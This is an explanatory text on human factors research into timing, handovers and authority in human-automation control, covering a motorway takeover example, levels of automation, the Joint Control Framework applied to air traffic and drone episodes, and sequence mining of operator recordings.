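# Timing and control in human-automation work: time pressure, handovers and shifts of authority

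## Control, authority and time in work shared with automation

People and technical systems run many processes together. Two pilots and an autopilot fly an airliner, a control-room crew and its alarm systems run a refinery, and a driver and a driving system keep a car in its lane. In human factors research, which studies such work, the operator is the person responsible for the process while it runs. Automation is any technical system, including AI, that senses, advises, decides or acts on the process. Early researchers asked which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and in 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a well-known list of what each does better. Later researchers also studied timing. A transfer of control between automation and operator, called a handover, can happen within seconds, and its success depends on when each of them notices the problem, decides and acts.

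### An episode on a motorway

In a hypothetical case, a car drives itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while its driver reads a message. Roadworks close the lane 350 metres ahead. Under this car's terms of use, the manufacturer is responsible for the driving until the automation sounds a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control. The driver is responsible from that moment. The driver can override the automation at any time with the pedals or the wheel, except that the automation blocks any steering movement that would hit another vehicle.

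| Second | Event | Controls speed | Controls steering | Prevails if they differ | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | First cones come into view | Automation | Automation | Driver | Manufacturer |
| 1.5 | Takeover request sounds | Automation | Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3.0 | Driver looks up | Automation | Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 5.5 | Driver brakes | Driver | Automation | Driver | Driver |
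| 6.5 | Driver turns the wheel; a van is alongside, and the automation holds the lane | Driver | Automation | Automation, for steering | Driver |
| 7.5 | Van has passed; driver steers | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 10.5 | Car is in the next lane, about 60 metres short of the cones | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |

Control is the ability to keep a process within wanted limits by seeing, deciding and acting in time. The driver gained control of the speed at 5.5 seconds and of the steering at 7.5 seconds. Authority is the right, or the technical power, to have one's decision carried out when human and automation differ. The driver had authority over the speed from the start but did not use it for 5.5 seconds, and she lost authority over the steering for one second because of the van. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. Laws, contracts and manuals assign it beforehand,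 and courts and investigators judge it afterwards. In this case, responsibility moved at 1.5 seconds, before the driver had looked at the road.

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate these terms to ability. Together, the terms lead to a sensible design rule that nobody should have more responsibility than their authority and ability cover. The invented car breaks that rule for several seconds, and real systems can break it for much longer. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for the result. The public does seem to hold them responsible. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite a study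 that asked people who was to blame for a crash after a sudden automation failure. The driver could have prevented the crash only by staying aware of the situation, and respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

### The control loop, and processes that do not wait

Control is a loop in which someone perceives the state of the process, decides what to do, acts, and sees the effect, which starts the next round. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and … control systems*, draw the loop as a circle with the human on one half and the automation on the other. They mark three points on it: where the operator can receive information, where the operator can decide, and where the operator can affect the process. Their Joint Control Framework places such points on a timeline.

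The last step, seeing the effect, is easily overlooked. Operators who act without it are working open-loop, relying only on what they expect to happen. Skilled people can do this for a while. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants that is still a starting point for the field, describes operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators bring the output smoothly to its target with the minimum number of actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. A novice has to wait for feedback, and then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading means a fault in the plant or a misjudged correction.

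How much the timing of the loop matters depends on what sets the pace. A person writing a plan can stop to think without making the plan worse, but a car at 30 metres per second travels another 30 metres for every second of thought. Lundberg and Johansson call the first kind of work self-paced and the second process-paced. They place much real work in between, comparing it to steering a canoe down a series of rapids. Organisations also set a pace, for instance when a decision has to wait for a scheduled meeting.

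A process that does not wait imposes a latest moment for each decision. In a study of power grids, railways and air traffic, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call it the Last Time To Decide and calculate it by simple subtraction:

latest time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Their example is an overloaded power line. The current heats the line, the metal expands, and at some point protective equipment disconnects it. An operator who wants to reroute the power must start early enough for the change to take effect before then. On the motorway, a car at constant speed would reach the cones after 11.7 seconds. If a lane change takes 3 seconds, the driver must begin it by 8.7 seconds. Braking first, as she did, moves that limit to about 10 seconds. So the deadline can depend on what the operator does, and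 a quick, crude action may be worth taking because it gives them time for a better one. Mussi and colleagues describe a slower process, in which railway controllers have minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure, and up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction.

### Sharing and trading control

Two agents can divide a control loop in two basic ways. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote that human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. For example, a driver shares control with a lane-keeping system that adds a gentle torque while the driver steers, and a pilot trades control with an autopilot that flies the cruise and returns control for the landing.

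Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, further divides sharing into three kinds. Automation can extend what a person can do, as power steering does. It can relieve the person of part of the effort, as lane-keeping torque does. Or the two can partition the job, with the driver steering while the computer keeps the speed. De Winter and colleagues define sharing more narrowly, requiring both to act together on a task that either could, under the right conditions, do alone. This excludes warnings and the computers that stabilise a military aircraft no human could fly unaided. A car with steering torque and adaptive cruise control has shared steering and traded speed. The disagreement is partly about what counts as one task, so an analyst does better to record speed and steering separately, as in the table above, than to ask whether "driving" is shared.

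Trading control creates a moment of transfer when each side may believe the other has control. A common safeguard is to let the automation withdraw only after it detects clear signs that the driver has returned, such as force on the wheel. Sharing control avoids most of this risk because the human stays in the loop, but it also keeps the human busy. In a paper that De Winter and colleagues wrote as a debate, Abbink argued that shared steering lets drivers catch the automation's errors when it reaches its limits, while the opposing side held that traded control does more for road safety. The two sides ended by agreeing that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. This is a reasoned judgement, since they could point to only a few studies that had compared the two directly.

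### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also gave the field its best-known scale, which runs from 1 to 10 and which Inagaki prints in simplified form. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, a short list, or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts by itself and informs the human afterwards, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

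Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by giving separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Automating even the first function can change when an operator enters the loop. In Inagaki's example, an engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after it reached the speed at which the crew committed to the take-off. Designers chose this delay to spare the pilots an alarm at a critical moment.

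Only level 6 contains a time limit, and no level specifies when control should move to another level. Inagaki objects to fixed allocation on this basis, arguing that designers who decide "who does what" must also decide "and when". Modern airliners can automate both lateral navigation (the route over the ground) and vertical navigation (climb and descent). Pilots usually handle both during take-off, may hand vertical navigation to automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to fix the allocation for the whole flight could automate neither, both, only lateral navigation or only vertical navigation, but none of these four options is practical.

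The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises a stronger criticism of level-of-automation scales, which is that they lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. It also includes a reply from the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argue that levels can and do change during operation and that designers need some way to describe how much a "semi-autonomous" system does. Their reply answers the objection about a fixed division of work, since an analyst can give each function a new level every second. But the analyst still has to record separately what triggered each change, how long it took and whether the operator noticed. Lundberg and Johansson add that older models assume a single automated system with one level, whereas today's control rooms often contain several systems, added over the years, that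 differ in level and do not always exchange information.

Some evidence suggests that the level and timing of automation have different effects. Kaber and Endsley varied both in a 2004 experiment that the National Academies cite. The level mainly affected people's situation awareness, while the amount of time they spent in automated versus manual control mainly affected their workload.

### What automation leaves to people

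Bainbridge's argument explains why handovers are hard even when the equipment works as designed. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and step in when something goes wrong. Interventions are therefore rare, and come when the process is already behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. But without practice, operators lose manual skill, especially the judgement of how strongly and exactly when to act, as well as the knowledge needed to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault.

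Awareness of the current state is a separate problem, and it matters more for timing. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in mind predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from automation at once has only minimal information. The driver in the invented episode could handle the wheel, but she steered towards the van because she had not been watching the next lane.

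Closer monitoring helps little, since Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so operators get the first usable sign late. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. With somewhat slower failures, highly practised manual responses can gain time, but people must rehearse them on realistic simulators. Operators of the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most training, because they intervene least often.

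She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the human factors profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its training schemes, procedures and designs would work if people could not adapt.

Researchers now call the resulting condition being out of the loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, define it for drivers in terms of physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who monitors without physical control is on the loop, and one who does neither is out of the loop. The National Academies' review supports the general pattern that more automation tends to improve results while it works and worsen them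 when it fails. Intermediate levels of automation help people keep track of the situation, though generally not enough to remove the problem.

The evidence that skills fade under automation is weaker than its reputation suggests. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental proof, because it would take a long study in which one group gave up automation and another kept it. They point to a comparison in which short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft. They also reanalysed a 1958 laboratory study of people who had learned to hold a model aeroplane steady. After one or two years without practice, participants initially performed worse than they had at the end of training, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. That is quick for retraining but far too slow for a driver who has only a few seconds to take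 over. Automation does not always reduce awareness either. In some driving experiments, it improved awareness when drivers had a reason to stay attentive.

### The joint system

The driver in the episode braked four seconds after the request, but whether that was fast enough also depended on when the automation made the request. If the request had come three seconds later and she had reacted just as quickly, she would have braked 95 metres from the cones, with room for an emergency stop but not for the manoeuvre she made. The automation's success depended in turn on her timing.

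In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, which treats the operators and the automation that together control a process as one unit, the joint system, and judges it by how well the whole keeps control. The underlying idea, as given in the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, is that a cognitive system "can control what it does". In *Work with technology*, a chapter from the same tradition, the human part can be a whole team of air traffic controllers, and the machine can be an aircraft, a train or a computer network. The analyst therefore has to decide where the system ends. In the motorway case, the driver and car are enough to explain the late lane change, but an inquiry into why the roadworks came as a surprise might include the road authority and its map data.

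Treating the two as one unit does not dissolve responsibility, which still falls on particular people and organisations. It does change the order of the work, because questions of blame or redesign have to wait until the sequence of events is clear. Someone who analyses or designs such a system needs to ask:

1. Who perceived, decided and did what, and at which second?
2. Was the episode a one-off, or does the same pattern recur in longer recordings?
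3. How much time did the situation allow, and how much did the operator need?
4. How long do handovers take when researchers measure them, and what makes them longer?
5. As time runs short, does the operator still plan ahead or only react?
6. Do deadlines make people lean more, or less, on advice from AI?
7. Whose decision should prevail when there are only seconds to act?
8. When should control change hands, how often, and at whose initiative?
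9. How many vehicles or AI agents can one person supervise before several need attention at once?

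## Reconstructing an episode on a timeline

In the motorway episode, the driver looked up at 3.0 seconds and braked at 5.5. The table leaves out what she saw in those two and a half seconds, what she thought was happening, and when she decided to brake. An investigator would need all of this to explain why she then steered towards the van. An analyst can add these steps with the Joint Control Framework.

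Lundberg and Johansson developed the framework because two schools of cognitive systems engineering had described control differently. Jens Rasmussen's school focused on control through structures, such as automation that keeps a process within limits, while Hollnagel and Woods focused on control through continuous action. Both schools ranked activities from concrete to abstract in much the same way, but their models could not show how an episode unfolds over time. The framework merges the two rankings and adds a timeline. Analysts map the processes, give each exchange a level and draw the result as a diagram, usually going back and forth between these steps.

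### Mapping the processes

The analyst begins by listing the processes under way and who controls each one. Lundberg and Johansson call the controlling party the subject and whatever it controls the object. An air traffic controller with two aircraft starts with two processes, and much of the skill is in combining them into one plan. If both aircraft need the same runway, they depend on each other until one is out of the way. On the motorway, the car's approach to the cones is one process and the van's movement in the next lane is another.

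Automation is an object while the operator monitors or adjusts it, and a subject while it works on the traffic or the plant. It can change from one to the other within an episode. Disturbances need a similar choice, because an operator may try to control the disturbance itself or only its effects.

### Giving each exchange a level

Next, the analyst decides how abstract each exchange is. Lundberg and Johansson use six levels. The top two concern why people act, the middle two what they want done, and the bottom two how they do it.

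| Level | What belongs there | On the motorway | In air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | What kind of situation this is | The lane ahead is closed | Two aircraft are in conflict |
| 5 Effects | Goals and purposes | Pass the roadworks without a collision | Safe and efficient traffic |
| 4 Values | Priorities, trade-offs, measures | How hard to brake with traffic behind | How long a detour to accept for a wider margin |
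| 3 Generic | Reusable plans and patterns | Change lanes | Turn an aircraft or change its altitude |
| 2 Implementation | The plan fitted to this situation | Slow down and move in behind the van | A particular turn for a particular aircraft |
| 1 Physical | Objects, their status, physical actions | Cones, van, pedal, wheel | Position, altitude and speed |

Frames are easy to overlook because people often take them for granted, yet they determine much of what follows. In Lundberg and Johansson's example, an emergency service sees a fire as something to contain and put out, while other people might see it as a danger to run from or a natural event to leave alone. Each view leads to different goals and plans.

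The level depends on what an exchange means for the process. A lever that sets how automation balances two goals belongs on level 4, while a lever that sets a vehicle's speed belongs on level 1, although both are physical objects. If an operator wants to change the balance between two goals but has only the speed lever, the analyst puts the decision on level 4 and the action on level 1. The operator must bridge the gap between these levels with skill and knowledge.

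People do not have to pass through the levels in order. An experienced operator may recognise a situation from a few cues and go directly to a familiar procedure without weighing goals. The analyst should therefore not add steps just because a complete line of reasoning would include them.

### Drawing the score

The diagram, called a score, has six horizontal lines, one for each level, with time running from left to right. Analysts mark the joints on these lines, using different colours for perceptions, decisions and actions. Each process has its own score, and all the scores share one time axis.

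In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, a study of city drone traffic, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) first chose the processes, then wrote down in sequence what the operator saw, decided and did. They then divided the episode into parts and settled the levels last. This order is practical because analysts can agree on the sequence with colleagues before arguing about abstraction.

Lundberg and Johansson's first worked example is a landing clearance in an air traffic control tower simulator. The controller identifies the aircraft (A), checks the wind (B), and checks the runway before giving permission to land (C). The table below shows their score, in which P stands for perception, D for decision and A for action.

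| Level | A: aircraft | B: wind | C: runway and clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | D: it is ready to land | | D: it is clear to land |
| 5 Effects | | | |
| 4 Values | | | |
| 3 Generic | | D: the wind suits the planned landing | A: permission to proceed |
| 2 Implementation | | | D: is the runway clear? |
| 1 Physical | P: position and call sign | P: wind reading; A: wind passed to the pilot | P: several points along the runway; A: runway named |

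The controller takes in everything on level 1 and decides on levels 2, 3 and 6. No equipment combines the readings into a statement such as "runway clear", so the controller must do this mentally for each landing. The empty lines reflect a routine landing, with no conflict between goals for the controller to weigh.

### Two episodes with drones

The second example is a design concept for managing heavy drone traffic over a city. A coloured map shows the operator how congested or noisy each area is. This is a level 4 measure, and the operator acts on the same level by setting a limit. The automation then adjusts the traffic, for example by letting fewer drones take off, and the operator watches the effect on the map. In the second half of the episode, the operator inspects the flights that the automation is about to refuse, and approves or cancels them one by one. The work has dropped from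 level 4 to level 1, and the operator is controlling the traffic by hand.

That score gives only the order of events. In their drone study, Lundberg and colleagues also timed each joint from a recording of a simulation. Two delivery services wanted to fly from neighbouring hubs, and the operator had to stop their drones from getting in each other's way. These are some of the main entries:

| Time (min:s) | Joint | Level | What happened |
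|---|---|---|---|
| 0:16 | Perception | Generic | The routes of services A and B cross |
| 0:16 | Decision | Frames | The services may come into conflict |
| 1:08 | Perception | Implementation | The simulation shows conflicts |
| 1:33 | Decision | Frames | Services conflict over the hubs |
| 1:47 | Action | Generic | Adds a zone around each hub, closed to the other service |
| 2:15 | Perception | Implementation | Conflicts remain between the hubs |
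| 2:40 | Action | Implementation | Changes the flight levels of service A |
| 2:54 | Perception | Implementation | The conflicts have gone |
| 3:23 | Decision | Frames | The services no longer conflict |

A timeline makes it possible to measure how long parts of the work took. The first correction came 39 seconds after conflicts became visible, and the second came 25 seconds after the operator saw that some remained. The complete list contains 15 perceptions and 6 actions, all at levels 2 and 3, and 10 decisions, all at levels 4 to 6. The operator could see every predicted conflict on the map but had to judge unaided whether there were too many. A count of conflicts beside an agreed limit would have presented the information at the level of that decision.

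These times are weak evidence of how fast a controller would be under pressure. The researchers played the scenario themselves, several times, and the simulated services did not yet have permission to fly, so nothing would have gone wrong if they had taken longer. In an earlier version, the drones were already in the air, and the operator dealt with conflicts as they arose. After considering the timing, the researchers moved the task to the planning stage, where the operator can run the traffic in fast-forward and solve the problem before take-off.

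### Reading the patterns

The order of the joints can suggest how someone keeps control. Lundberg and Johansson interpret a perception followed by a decision as feedback control, in which the operator responds to what the process has done. A decision followed by a perception suggests feedforward control, in which the operator acts on a plan or expectation. The runway check in step C suggests feedforward control because the controller already expects the landing to continue and looks at the runway to confirm that it can. However, every decision in a control loop has a perception on either side, so the apparent order can depend on where the analyst starts the episode. It helps to ask whether the operator could have made the decision without the latest reading.

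The distance between levels shows where the operator has to do mental work. If the designers removed the congestion map from the drone system, the operator would see only moving dots on level 1 and would have to estimate congestion from them. The gap is reversed if the map stays but the operator can steer only single drones. The operator then knows that an area is too crowded, but has to work out which drones to move and how the moves will change the total.

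Perception, decision and action can also occur on the same level, as when the operator reads the map and sets a limit on it. Designers often describe the aim of such an arrangement as giving people the right information at the right time. Lundberg and Johansson consider this unattainable as a general rule, since nobody can predict when an object will appear on a runway or a system will break down. An operator may also distrust the figure on the display and want to see how the system arrived at it.

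Distrust becomes more important when advanced automation plans and the human supervises. The score then has the operator's joints on the upper levels and the automation's work on the lower ones. To check a plan, the operator has to work down from the congestion limit to the procedure, and then to the flights it affects. With simple automation, people have to work in the other direction, from details to the overall picture. A display for checking plans therefore needs to show how one level follows from another, as well as the details of each level.

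Automation can also monitor the operator. A tower system with eye tracking might record which objects a controller looks at and infer the task from them, although different tasks can involve similar eye movements. A spoken landing clearance is better evidence of the task. After the controller gives one, the system could search its records for the runway check that should have come first, and compare what the controller looked at with what its sensors detected.

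In an extreme case, the roles reverse and the machine directs the person. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of an aircraft's ground proximity warning system, which sounds the command "pull up" when the aircraft is dangerously close to the terrain. They treat the warning system as the subject and the pilot as the object, because the pilot has practically no choice but to obey. A log of control movements would not show this, because the pilot still moves the controls, but an analyst can show on a score that the decision came from the machine.

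### A runway incursion

The method is most useful when several processes interfere with one another. *Untangling Complexity in Control Process Interactions*, by Nylin, Vrotsou and colleagues, applies it to a simulated episode at Stockholm's Arlanda airport. A controller had cleared an aircraft, DLH4YJ, for take-off. Another departing aircraft, NTJ228G, entered the runway without permission (a runway incursion). At the same time, the pilot of a third aircraft, SEMBJ, flying over the airport, called on the radio. The controller noticed the incursion at the last second and stopped DLH4YJ.

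An earlier analysis of the same recording, made with eye-tracking glasses, had produced tables of events and of how the controller's gaze was divided among areas. Nylin and colleagues redrew the episode as four scores, one for each of the three aircraft and one for everything else the controller was doing. The table below follows the three aircraft in order, without a scale in seconds.

| Stage | SEMBJ, overhead | NTJ228G, on the ground | DLH4YJ, departing |
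|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | Has clearance to take off |
| 2 | Pilot calls on the radio | Enters the runway without permission | |
| 3 | | | Controller sees the danger, decides to cancel the take-off and stops the aircraft |
| 4 | | | Controller reconsiders the whole situation |
| 5 | | Controller twice decides, gives an instruction and hears the reply, to get the aircraft off the runway | |

With one score per aircraft, the analyst can see three separate demands arriving almost together, whereas in a single list the radio call would be one more event among many. The scores also leave out actions unrelated to the traffic. Controllers often move aircraft labels to tidy the screen, or fiddle with the controls, and an automatic log records these movements along with the important ones.

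The recording contained no decisions, so the first version of the scores had only perceptions and actions. Nylin and colleagues then added decisions where they thought the controller must have made them. They put the decision to cancel the take-off right beside the action, as an immediate reaction that needed no new plan. They placed a second decision later, on the level of frames, when the controller recognised the situation as a runway incursion and began to plan a way out. It is plausible that in an emergency the controller acted first and worked out the rest later, but the recording would look the same if the controller had understood everything at once.

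The score shows only that the radio call and the incursion overlapped. That timing fits Nylin and colleagues' description of the call as drawing attention away from the runway. To establish that the call delayed the discovery, researchers would need to compare this run with others in which nobody called, or at least show from the gaze data that the controller stopped a runway check to answer.

### Late discoveries in three kinds of traffic

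A controller who is answering one aircraft may miss a problem with another, and the same might happen in other control rooms. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, compared air, vessel and train traffic control in Sweden. Episodes of this kind are rare in real traffic and hard to produce on demand in a simulator, so the researchers held two full-day workshops with operators.

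At the first workshop, participants identified a problem shared by vessel, train and air traffic work, a deviation that the operator should have managed better. Experts then prepared one scenario for each domain. Eight operators, all with more than five years' experience, worked on these at the second workshop: three from vessel traffic, three from train traffic and two from air traffic. They spent ten minutes writing on sticky notes what they would see, decide and do, then arranged the notes on a shared timeline. The researchers later used software called the JCF Editor to divide each timeline into separate scores.

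They also added markers to the notation. One, the deviation, marks the moment when a sign of trouble is visible but the operator has not seen it. Another marks when the operator draws a conclusion from what they have seen. The interval between the two shows how long the problem went unrecognised.

| | Air traffic control | Vessel traffic service | Train traffic management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed problem | Two aircraft are again heading too close together | A ship has missed a turn and is heading for shallow water | A signal is still at stop ahead of a train |
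| Operator's activity | Handling a request for a direct route | Answering a call from another ship | Monitoring all trains in the area |
| Discovery | Controller returns to monitoring and checks the conflict display | Operator returns to scanning the traffic | The driver stops and telephones |
| Possible response | Instruct the aircraft | Inform and advise the ship, whose master decides | Set the signal to go |
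| Cost of delay | Growing risk of losing safe separation | Growing risk of running aground | An unnecessary stop, with further effects on traffic |

In the air traffic scenario, the controller had already solved a conflict between the two aircraft once. When it reappeared, a conflict detection tool displayed it, but the controller did not notice for four to five minutes. That left just enough time to keep the aircraft separated by the required 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. The ship took the longest to deal with once discovered. The operator had to find out by radio what the crew intended and whether they knew where they were, and meanwhile could not watch the rest of the traffic properly. The train was in no danger, because a separate safety system prevents trains from passing a stop signal.

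From these scores, Lundberg and colleagues identified a kind of activity between watching all the traffic and dealing with a single vehicle. They call it a process-in-focus, a problem that the operator has singled out from general monitoring and is now working on. It may involve several vehicles, as in a conflict between aircraft, and fixed features such as islands or railway signals. Their main finding is that trouble arises in the shift between general monitoring and a process-in-focus, because operators have to concentrate on a problem to solve it but stop looking for others while they do.

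The finding fits the air and vessel scenarios well, since in both the operator was busy with a call when the new problem appeared. It fits the train scenario less well, because no other problem occupied the controller, who overlooked a small white symbol during general monitoring. The domains also look similar partly because the researchers asked for a shared problem and built all three scenarios around it. The comparison shows that experienced operators in each domain find this kind of lapse realistic, but not how often it happens or whether it is the most important problem in each control room. Lundberg and colleagues warn that other cases from the same domains might differ considerably.

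Lundberg and colleagues doubt that adding alarms or making warnings more noticeable would help much on its own, mainly because the conflict tool had already displayed the problem and the experts did not regard the tool as fully effective. Its early predictions are uncertain because wind can change an aircraft's path, and some of the conflicts it displays never happen, so the controller has to judge each one. An alert can also interrupt more urgent work.

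Lundberg and colleagues' deeper objection is that the tool's warnings may not match the problem as the operator sees it. Operators decide for themselves which vehicles and circumstances make up a problem, while the tool projects aircraft along their flight plans and checks where they come too close. A mismatched warning may pull the operator away from a sensible pattern of scanning, and in the worst case, human and automation may work against each other. The researchers make an exception for vessel traffic, where highlighting a ship could help an operator who has to find it on the screen during a radio call.

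The scenario shows that information on a display can go unread for minutes, but it does not justify doubting alarms in general, because the operators did not try a louder or better-timed warning. In the train scenario, the only sign was a tiny symbol, and a simple alert that a train was approaching a forgotten stop signal might well have worked. Lundberg and colleagues see more promise in automation that adapts to what the operator is doing and holds back a minor warning while the operator is busy with a dangerous conflict. This would require the automation to recognise the operator's current process-in-focus, which remains a research problem. Automation could also take over all general monitoring, but only if it could detect every kind of problem, and operators would then have to learn each situation from scratch when it called them in.

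### How far to trust a score

A recording gives exact times for glances, radio calls and mouse clicks, but the analyst must infer the decisions. In a workshop, operators can explain their decisions, but they describe what they would do in an imagined case. The 2024 study also did not aim at exact timing, so its scores are a poor basis for calculating how much time an operator needs, apart from the four to five minutes in the air traffic scenario. An analyst can combine exact times with explanations by showing operators a recording of their own work and asking what they were thinking, although hindsight may influence their answers.

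Coding involves judgement, even with a good recording. In the timed drone score by Lundberg and colleagues, starting the simulation of a delivery service counts as an action, while starting the fast-forward a few seconds later counts as a perception. Both are commands to the same simulator, and neither affects any real traffic. The choice is defensible, since the operator used fast-forward to see something, but another analyst might well have coded it as an action and counted seven actions instead of six. Such differences hardly matter for understanding one episode, but they matter a great deal when someone counts joints to compare two designs or two groups of operators.

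Nylin and colleagues warn that manual coding may take too long for large data sets and relies heavily on the analyst's expertise. They suggest combining it with sequence mining, in which a computer searches long recordings for recurring patterns.

When Lundberg and Johansson introduced the framework, they had not tested it in a completed design project or compared the effort it takes with that of other methods. Since then, researchers have used it more than they have tested it. The designers of an air traffic interface, the *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, chose it mainly because it describes control over time. Mussi and colleagues recommend it for power grids, railways and air traffic, together with ecological interface design, which displays the limits within which a process can run safely. They think ecological interface design helps designers choose what to show and the Joint Control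 Framework helps them choose when. Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators*, based an assistant partly on the framework and tried it with four operators in a simulator. The operators liked the idea but criticised the timing of the assistant's messages. The trial tested only the assistant, and its designers could have got the same result with another method.

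Much of this work comes from Lundberg and his colleagues at Linköping University, and Lundberg also co-wrote the article by Mussi and colleagues. The group is still developing the software, according to the university's research page *Human-AI/Automation Joint Control*. Söderholm's *Pace* describes one project there, which aims to produce computer-readable scores with measurements of decision time. The project has collected eye movements, control actions and radio conversations from people supervising autonomous vessels, but the results are still to come.

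No published study seems to have tested whether two analysts working separately would draw the same score from the same recording. Anyone using the method in an investigation can test this on a small scale by asking a colleague to code part of the episode independently. It also helps to label every inferred decision as such, so that readers do not mistake it for something the recording captured.

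## Finding recurring patterns in longer recordings

A whole shift is too long to score by hand. Eye-tracking glasses that sample 50 times a second produce 180,000 gaze points an hour, on top of radio calls, mouse clicks and system logs. The analyst can mine this material to see whether an event in one episode, such as a skipped runway check, was a one-off or a habit, and which other parts of the recording are worth a separate score.

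The search works on a sequence of separate events, so an analyst first has to convert the recording into that form. For gaze data, the analyst divides the operator's view into areas and lists the visits to each. For logs, the analyst assigns a code to each type of command. Speech takes the most work. David, Schraagen and Endedijk (2022), in *Toward the incorporation of temporal interaction analysis techniques*, reviewed seven ways of studying interaction over time and found that most still depend on people to transcribe and code the conversation. Analysts can avoid this work by recording only who spoke and when, but they then lose what was said.

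### Counting transitions

Suppose that automation proposes changes to a process, and an operator checks and approves each one. An invented log shows who acted at each step, with A for automation and H for human:

A H H A H H A A

In the first two rounds, the automation proposes a change and the operator checks and approves it. In the third, the automation proposes a change and carries it out without waiting. The simplest analysis counts how often each agent follows the other:

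| | Next: A | Next: H |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 1 | 2 |
| After H | 2 | 2 |

The human followed the automation in two cases out of three. To judge whether this is more than chance, the analyst compares it with the number expected if order did not matter. The human comes second in four of the seven transitions, so the expected number is 3 × 4/7, or about 1.7. Two is close to that, and seven transitions are too few to support a conclusion. Lag sequential analysis applies this comparison to long recordings. According to David and colleagues, the analyst must name the pairs of interest in advance, and can also compare events two or more steps apart.

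A check always led to an approval, and an approval to a new proposal. The table obscures this pattern because checks and approvals are both coded H, and H and A are equally likely to come after H, which makes the operator look unpredictable. The analyst could reveal the pattern by giving checks and approvals separate codes, or by comparing steps three apart, where the same agent appears in four cases out of five.

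Transition counts also depend on the time step. If the log has one entry per second and a check lasts ten seconds, that check adds nine transitions from H to H, and the table reflects duration more than order. A single table for a whole recording also assumes that the chance of each transition stays the same throughout (stationarity). A handover breaks this assumption, because the operator and the automation behave differently before and after it. Comparing separate tables for routine work and emergencies is safer.

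### Mining for sequences

Sequential pattern mining can find longer patterns that nobody has specified in advance. Here are four invented recordings of the same kind of work:

| Recording | Sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A alerts, H checks, A proposes, H approves |
| 2 | A alerts, A proposes, H checks, H approves |
| 3 | A proposes, H checks, H approves |
| 4 | A alerts, A proposes, H approves |

The analyst chooses a minimum support, which is the number of recordings that must contain a pattern, and sets it here at three. A common method then grows patterns one event at a time:

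1. Count the recordings that contain each action. All four actions pass, with at least three recordings each.
2. Pick one action, such as "A proposes", and keep only what comes after it in each recording.
3. Count again in these remainders. "H approves" appears in all four, but "H checks" appears in only two and drops out.
4. Add the surviving action to the pattern, giving "A proposes, H approves", and repeat until nothing passes.

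The method allows other events between the proposal and the approval, so it correctly reports that approval followed the proposal in every recording. It does not show the more important fact that in recordings 1 and 4, the operator approved the proposal without checking anything after it appeared. The safer sequence, with a check between the two, fell below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold everywhere would bring the pattern back, but in a large data set it would also add many irrelevant ones. *Interactive Visual Sequence Mining based on Pattern-Growth* (Vrotsou and Nordman, 2014) describes a system that lets the analyst steer the search instead. It displays the patterns as a tree, and the analyst clicks on a branch to grow it by one event. The analyst can also set a new threshold for that branch alone or stop growing it. A second view shows where the pattern occurs in the data. In the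 example, the analyst would lower the threshold to two only after "A proposes". The demonstration used the daily activities of 3,626 Swedish teachers, but the method works for any sequence of events.

Counting recordings is no use when there is only one long recording. Vrotsou and Nordman (2020), in *A window-based approach for mining long duration event-sequences*, solved this by sliding a time window along the recording, one step at a time:

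support = windows that contain the pattern ÷ (length of recording + length of window − 1)

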